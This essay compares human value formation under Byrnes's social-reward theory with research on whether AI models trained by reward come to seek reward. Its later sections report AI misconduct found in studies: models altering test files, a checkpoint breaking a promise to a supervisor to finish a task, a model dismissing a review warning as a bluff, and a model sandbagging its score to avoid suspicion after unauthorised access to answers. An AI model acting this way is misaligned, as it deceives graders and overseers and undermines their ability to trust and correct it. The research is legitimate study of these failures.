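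The things people take pride in could come from others or from their own tastes. Byrnes imagines Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may have started by admiring people who loved wine. Or he may have loved wine first, come to admire others who loved it, and then felt proud to be like them. Byrnes says his own scruples about honesty developed in the second way, from a dislike of being confused.

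He is less sure whether pride would survive if there were no chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, which suggests that a person too powerful to be caught might lie freely. But he dreads being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't mind, and annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride can restrain even the very powerful, but only if it develops in the right way. This is one man's introspection, and other people may be honest for different reasons.

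A reader of Byrnes's work complained that if Approval Reward can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything. The criticism is fair, because imagined approval is hard to observe and a defender can usually think of somebody who would have approved. The idea would be easier to test if researchers could measure how strongly each person responds to real approval, and then check whether those who respond most also follow norms most closely when alone.

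### Ten days of worse and worse deals

Byrnes's view most resembles misalignment in its account of how far reward changes what people want. He calls the process that adjusts desires to fit the reward function *sculpting*. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that sculpting can go too far, because a learner whose desires fit the reward function perfectly will exploit every mistake in it. Reward only partly updates people's desires, sometimes because they avoid experiences, such as taking addictive drugs, that would change what they want.

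Byrnes thinks innate circuits also limit the updating. He imagines an all-powerful stranger called Omega, who visits him every day with a button. On day 1, pressing it would prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect us, and Byrnes would press it. The offers get worse, and by day 10 the button would get his spouse a bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens. Byrnes would refuse, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

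A simple reward learner might not. Byrnes compares himself with an AI whose rewards are behaviour-based and which sometimes breaks rules without getting caught. Each success brings reward, so the AI learns that breaking rules in secret is good, and it goes on to worse things. One difference is that pressing the button does have consequences for Byrnes, because he knows the aliens would suffer and finds the thought immediately unpleasant.

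This raises the question of why the unpleasantness doesn't wear off, since the predictor that responds to suffering is learned and could also unlearn. Suppose it gives −5 to the thought of hurting the aliens, and the tea is worth 1. No alien is ever present to set off the innate detectors. If the predictor treated the absence of a signal from them as a correction and moved halfway to 0 each day, its response would be about −0.01 after nine days, and the tea would outweigh it.

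Byrnes answers that the predictor learns only when the senses detect a person, though it still responds to thoughts about people at other times. Its response on day 10 is therefore still −5, and the deal is worth 1 − 5 = −4. This would also explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray friends who are out of sight.

Whether this is misalignment depends on what we count as the reward function. These aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so the innate detectors wouldn't respond to them even in person. If the reward function is only those detectors, concern for the aliens is an error that learning never corrects, which is close to Pope's view of human values. But if it also includes the learned predictor, the thought of hurting the aliens brings negative reward, and refusing the tea is consistent with the reward function. Byrnes says that the usual categories of misalignment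 become less useful when rewards depend on thoughts.

If the predictor counts, many acts of kindness are poor evidence that people give up reward for others, because being cruel would have felt worse. One of Byrnes's readers imagined a better case, with two buttons. Each makes a rabbit vanish and then makes you forget it, but one hurts the rabbit first. You would feel the same afterwards either way, so someone who chose only by predicting their later feelings would have no reason to prefer either button. Most people would presumably still press the one that doesn't hurt the rabbit. Byrnes can explain this by how bad the idea of hurting the rabbit feels now.

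The alien story is a thought experiment, but real people do become callous. Slave owners saw the people they enslaved every day, so their predictors had plenty of chances to learn. Byrnes can reply that slave owners had come to see enslaved people as unimportant or less than human. That may be true, but a theory that allows for both compassion and indifference needs to predict when each will occur.

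Pausing the updates also causes a problem, because an old reaction may no longer fit as people's understanding of the world changes. Some people feel for teddy bears, and others feel nothing for bees until they read an essay about them. Byrnes calls this a dilemma, because a predictor that keeps learning can stop producing concern for absent people, while one that stops learning can't correct its mistakes. He has not found a solution that satisfies him.

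### How much evidence is there?

There is reasonable evidence that animals respond innately to one another's feelings. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* describes sharing another's feelings as a biological response that evolved with parental care and group living and is found in many species. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards.

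The selective help fits a circuit that distinguishes friends from enemies. But as Byrnes points out, his circuit isn't needed to explain either study's results. Rats might squeak in a particular way when they are happy, and other rats might find that squeak rewarding.

Nobody has identified the groups of brain cells that the theory depends on. Byrnes guesses that most of them are in the hypothalamus and suggests that researchers look for the brain's innate face detector and trace where its signals go. He describes his specific proposals about social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he is still revising them. In June 2026, he added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of why people like and admire one another, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

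The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) offers a simpler explanation of empathy, which Byrnes disputes in *Against empathy-by-default*. Millidge thinks that the brain learns to predict its own rewards and that these predictions carry over to other people, so empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits. For example, if you have learned that a burnt hand is bad, someone else's burnt hand will seem bad too.

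Byrnes replies that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that look alike, such as tofu and feta. Someone else's burn doesn't hurt you, so without an innate social reward you would soon learn to ignore it. This is a good objection to the idea that empathy would last by itself, but it assumes that this learning is fast. If it were slow or incomplete, Millidge's explanation could still account for some kindness, which would then come from a mismatch with the reward function.

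### A childhood with different rewards

Byrnes's view and shard theory agree that reward teaches people to want things other than reward. They differ mainly in how much they expect from innate social rewards. Neither side has published a direct comparison, but these predictions seem to follow:

| Person | Byrnes's view | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Usual social rewards, harsh culture | Sympathises with friends, but may take pride in harshness | Values depend on which social events brought reward |
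| No innate social rewards, loving family | Values people mainly for what they provide | Might come to care about people through the food, warmth and comfort they bring |
| Strong Approval Reward, weak Sympathy Reward | Is kind mostly where kindness is admired | Much the same, if most social rewards came from approval |

The clearest difference is in the second row, and psychopathy may be the closest thing to a natural test of it. Byrnes suspects the main cause of psychopathy is unusually low physical arousal, which would make "importance" very small in the formula above. If it were 0.1, a close friend's distress would bring a reward of −0.3 instead of −6, while hunger and pain would be as strong as usual. This would explain how someone could grow up in an affectionate family and still feel little for other people.

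The explanation fits, but it is hard to distinguish from other explanations. People with psychopathy may also pay less attention to other people's feelings or learn less from punishment, and either could make them callous even if their social rewards were ordinary. Byrnes makes a related prediction that would be easier to check. People with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, may barely react to a stranger across the room but still react when someone looks them in the eye. They should care more about admiration, relative to compassion, than other people do. Byrnes had not looked for evidence of this when he proposed it.

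The two theories might also differ on what would happen to a parent who lost these rewards as an adult, perhaps through a brain injury, and went on living with their children. In Byrnes's account, desires last only while they predict reward, so the parent's love should fade unless something else about the children remained rewarding. In shard theory, the love could more easily last, because a parent who still valued the children could keep up the habits that sustained it. Byrnes accepts that people sometimes protect their desires like this, so the disagreement may be about how long such a parent could keep doing so.

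## Do trained AI models pursue reward itself? Evidence to 2026

Researchers can run experiments on AI models that they can't run on people. They can't, for example, switch off a parent's social rewards to see how long love for the children lasts. Experiments like this are possible on models because developers write the reward function, record every reward and can save copies of a model throughout its training. Models differ from people in many ways, but they are the only capable learners whose training signal anyone knows exactly.

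### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right-hand end, often past the coin.

This is an inner alignment failure, much like the red-door example Hubinger and colleagues had imagined three years earlier. The agent could still play the game well, but it headed for a place that had always come with reward in training, not for the coin or for reward itself. Its aim survived partly because training had stopped. With further training, it would probably have found the coin in its new positions.

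The agent also had no concept of reward, so it could hardly have aimed at it, but language models do have the concept. In a 2024 study at Anthropic, Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks, each of which allowed more serious cheating than the last. In the final task, the model could edit the code of its own reward function, but it almost never did. Turner gives the number of edits as 8 in 33,000 trials, while the study's own count was 45 in 32,768, or about one in 700.

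Turner thinks this supports his 2022 argument that reward mostly builds motives aimed at things other than reward. Metoyer cites the same study as evidence that models trained to cheat can go on to tamper with their own reward. Both descriptions are fair, because the tampering was rare but nobody had trained the model to do it.

### Cheating on the test or changing the mark

By 2025, people were asking Turner whether he had been wrong, because language models cheated so often. For example, a model asked to write a function might write in the answers the tests expected. In December 2025 he replied that the usual name for this, "reward hacking", covers two things. *Specification gaming* means earning high reward through an unintended solution to the task. *Reward optimisation* means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the reward function so that it always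 returns the highest number. Turner thinks nearly all the cheating seen so far is specification gaming.

A pupil who memorises last year's answers is gaming the test. One who breaks into the school office to change the mark seems to want the mark itself, but may only want it to get into university.

The two kinds of cheating can be hard to tell apart. A reader of Turner's reply described a model that was supposed to make a function run quickly but instead overwrote the timer to always show zero seconds. Another reader answered that a timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera, so this is still specification gaming. That seems right, but we can infer little about the model's motive from which part of the system it changed.

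The reasoning that models write before they act doesn't settle the question either. Turner points out that when a model writes about getting higher reward, it might just be referring to doing the task well, or it might be imitating what people have written about AI. It might also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward can become a learner's main goal only if the learner thinks about reward early in training, when it wouldn't yet have learned what reward is. This still seems to describe people, who come to value their friends and interests long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model is first trained to predict text, some of it about reinforcement learning, so it learns what reward is before it is trained with reward. That text may also have taught it the stereotype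 that clever AI systems always pursue reward.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it. To prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice, it prefers more reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
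2. It came to do this through standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
3. It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The first condition is essentially the pizza test with a threshold. Turner's second prediction would fail only if the behaviour came from training by reward and not from text about AI in the model's training data. One way to show this would be to get the same result from a model trained without any text about AI. The second prediction is more relevant to people, because a baby's behaviour can't come from having read that people always seek reward.

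### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed would earn reward, rather than offering them Turner's choice. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, aims to measure *reward-seeking*, which is behaviour guided by beliefs about what the grader or reward process rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to do what they want behaves the same as one that aims for a high score.

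Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is unreliable, because capable models often identify such prompts as possible tests. The researchers therefore trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, meeting transcripts and style guides, that presented a claim about the grader as true. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

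They made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both kinds of mark work equally well. The measure is a subtraction:

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate of double quotes when users prefer them

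If the first copy used double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

The method depends on the two preferences conflicting. In an earlier version, the documents described only one preference, and models inferred everyone else's from it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that an invented European law required a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

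To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's openly available model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in the method's results. The researchers suspect that its training hadn't fully worked, since the original model already favoured the grader.

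### The broken promise

The main results come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved while it was being trained to be more capable. None had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks but uncertain on others.

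Another experiment tested honesty. To finish a programming task, the model needed a certain tool, and it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise, from about 300 attempts each:

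| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any deception as a failure. It then concluded that the grader would reject an honest refusal because the tests would fail, and it made the promise and broke it. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it may not be typical.

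The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that learning about the grader made the model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to regulators.

Training models to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for code that passed tests, and both learned to alter the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the average gap in favour of the grader on a choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list:

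| Model | Original version | Version trained to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned altering test files, so these models seem to have learned something more general than one trick. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov also trained both models on programming tasks that allowed cheating, and found that the trained models sought reward more than the untrained versions did. Their trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

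This is good evidence that training by reward can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks earns reward. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after the documents.

### Wanting approval or using it

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which reward conflicts with an instruction. A user asks the o3 model for an even number, for example, while a stray line in the prompt indicates that an odd number will score higher. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It did so when the line mentioned a reward, a score or a grade, but not when it mentioned a cost, so it wasn't just obeying any stray text. The late checkpoint also followed the hint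 after decoding it from an obscure programming language.

Warnings reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. When the prompt included a warning that a human would review the reasoning behind any answer that broke the user's instructions, the model sometimes decided this was a bluff. The finished version of o3, which had received safety training, followed the hint less. People in the discussion disagreed about how much safety training had removed the tendency and how much it had taught the model to recognise tests.

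They also disagreed about whether the late checkpoint pursued reward for its own sake. One commenter thought it must have, because a model with a secret long-term plan wouldn't reveal itself for such a small gain. A researcher who had worked on the test replied that we can't tell. The model had no safety training, so it had little reason to hide, and it might reasonably have expected no serious consequences if caught.

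The experiments with invented documents don't settle this either. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, some of the same researchers write that current models probably want approval for its own sake, though all their results fit both explanations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible.

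The list of open problems suggests testing this by changing a model's beliefs about whether the grader has any power over its future. Someone who flatters the boss only to get promoted should stop when the boss can no longer promote anyone, while someone who simply loves the boss's approval should carry on.

### Has anyone met Turner's conditions?

None of these results meets all three conditions. The late checkpoint's 87% is above Turner's threshold of 70%, but the model broke its promise in order to finish the task, so reward conflicted with honesty rather than with the task. In the experiments on coding style, the model could complete the task whichever style it chose. The odd-number test comes closest to the first condition, since an odd number fails the task, but it is a single narrow test and Turner asks for varied ones.

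The second condition looks easier to meet. Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about what the grader rewards, but the tendency to act on those beliefs grew during ordinary training.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because in these tests the models tried to satisfy the grader without interfering with it. Højmark and colleagues mention one incident that comes closer to meeting it. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This looks like deceiving the grader, but one incident doesn't establish a reliable preference.

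*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested models that graded their own work. According to Metoyer's summary, the models inflated their grades when those grades determined their reward. But reward strengthens giving high grades just as it would strengthen any other action, so a model could learn to inflate its grades without pursuing reward itself.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. Suppressing this awareness in a later model, Claude Fable 5, changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But the effects mostly concerned style and presentation, and Anthropic's report, quoted by a reader of the online summary *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief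 updates*, calls them "primarily superficial". Knowing about a grader can therefore influence a model's behaviour without causing most of it.

### A balance on the screen

AI models that carry out work often see a running measure of their success, such as an account balance. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, studied the effect of such displays in an artificial setting called MoneyWorld. After training with a display, models did whatever it rewarded, even in kinds of work they had not trained on and at the expense of the real task. When the researchers rewrote the display to favour a different action, the models switched to it. Models that had never seen the display in training stayed honest.

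A made-up example shows why seeing the display could make such a difference. Suppose that honest work always pays 4, and that one of four shortcuts pays 10 while the others pay nothing. Which shortcut pays changes each time, and only the display reveals it:

| Strategy | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Work honestly | 4 |
| Pick a shortcut at random | 2.5 |
| Read the display and take the shortcut that pays | 10 |

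Training would push a model towards reading the display if it can see it, and towards honest work otherwise. Che and Wu similarly conclude that models learn greed when following the display is rewarded.

The habit also overrode the models' earlier caution, even though the training tasks were harmless and had nothing to do with safety. A model that otherwise always took the safe action took an unsafe one whenever the display showed a reward for it, then went back to the safe action when the researchers hid the display. The effect appeared in models of different sizes and families.

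Che and Wu call this "addiction", but the models were following a number on a screen, not the signal that trains them. The number seems to have gained influence because it reliably indicated what would bring reward, much as the sound did for the mouse and money did for Mill's miser. Researchers could test whether such a model wants reward itself by telling it that the display is broken and that a different action will bring the real reward. If the model still followed the display, it would be attached to the display rather than to reward.

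### Satisfied but not finished

Metoyer, the source of the earlier result that rewards for satisfying bodily needs have a limit, also gave simulated agents a way to satisfy their needs directly. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also needed to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and relieving them brought reward. For some agents, an action that otherwise did nothing reset all three needs to zero.

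Each need started at 0.5, so the limit was 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however often an agent pressed reset. It could get up to 1 more by reaching the goal. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could get at least 1.46 in total (with later rewards counting for less) by pressing reset once or twice and then going to the goal.

The agents didn't learn to do this. With the reset action, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents with the reset action kept their needs low and earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned.

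These agents were wireheading, but they were poor reward maximisers. Their choices were close to random, and when needs grew slowly they pressed reset on only 6–10% of steps, compared with the 14% expected from choosing at random among their seven actions.

Part of the reason may be that a few presses keep the needs so low that other actions earn little reward. Opening a door brings a reward of 0.25 when the need is 0.5, but only 0.01 when the need is 0.1. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no rewards for needs learned the main task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset their needs learned it in 1 of 20.

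A small charge for each press solved the problem:

| Cost of each press | Runs in which the agent learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer's experiment shows that a learner can neglect its task for direct reward and end up with less reward overall. Similar behaviour in an animal or a person is therefore weak evidence that they maximise reward, since they may never have learned how rewarding the alternatives are. However, Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards, and the agents in the experiment are far simpler than a rat.

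### From models to people

The experiments show that training by reward doesn't by itself determine whether a learner will aim at reward. The agent in the coin game ignored reward, while the late o3 checkpoint often did what it predicted would be rewarded. Whether people are more like the agent or the checkpoint depends partly on how human learning differs from language model training.

A language model already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, while people value many other things before they hear of the brain's reward signal. If Byrnes's candy example is a good guide, this makes people less likely than language models to end up pursuing their reward signal. The argument is weaker for pleasure, because a child knows what it is like to feel good long before learning to read.

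Another difference is that a grader gives a model a single verdict on its work, so learning what the grader rewards helps with almost every task. People have no single judge to study, because they have many sources of reward, such as salt, warmth and company, each rewarding under different conditions. The nearest human equivalent to a grader is probably another person, such as a teacher or an employer. Reward-seeking in these models looks more like trying to please a boss than like Olds's rats pressing a lever. Some people spend their lives trying to please others, but approval is an event in the outside world and only one of the things that can trigger the brain's reward signal.

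People also keep learning all their lives, whereas developers usually stop changing a model's weights before they release it. With its weights fixed, the agent in the coin game could keep running to the right forever. A person's values are open to correction every day, so a value that lasted for decades without bringing any reward would be much stronger evidence of a lasting mismatch than the agent's behaviour is. Clear cases are hard to find, because someone who has cared about justice for 40 years has probably had some satisfaction from it. Lifelong learning also means that a drug can change what someone wants at any age.

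Finally, people have more control over what they experience than a model in training does. The trend in o3 fits Christiano's argument that training favours aiming at reward when doing the intended task doesn't earn the most reward. But a person can often avoid such situations, for example by leaving a job in which only flattery earns promotion. The o3 results may therefore be a better guide to people who can't easily change their circumstances. Pupils who can't leave a school that rewards only test scores, for instance, might come to care more about the scores and less about the subject.
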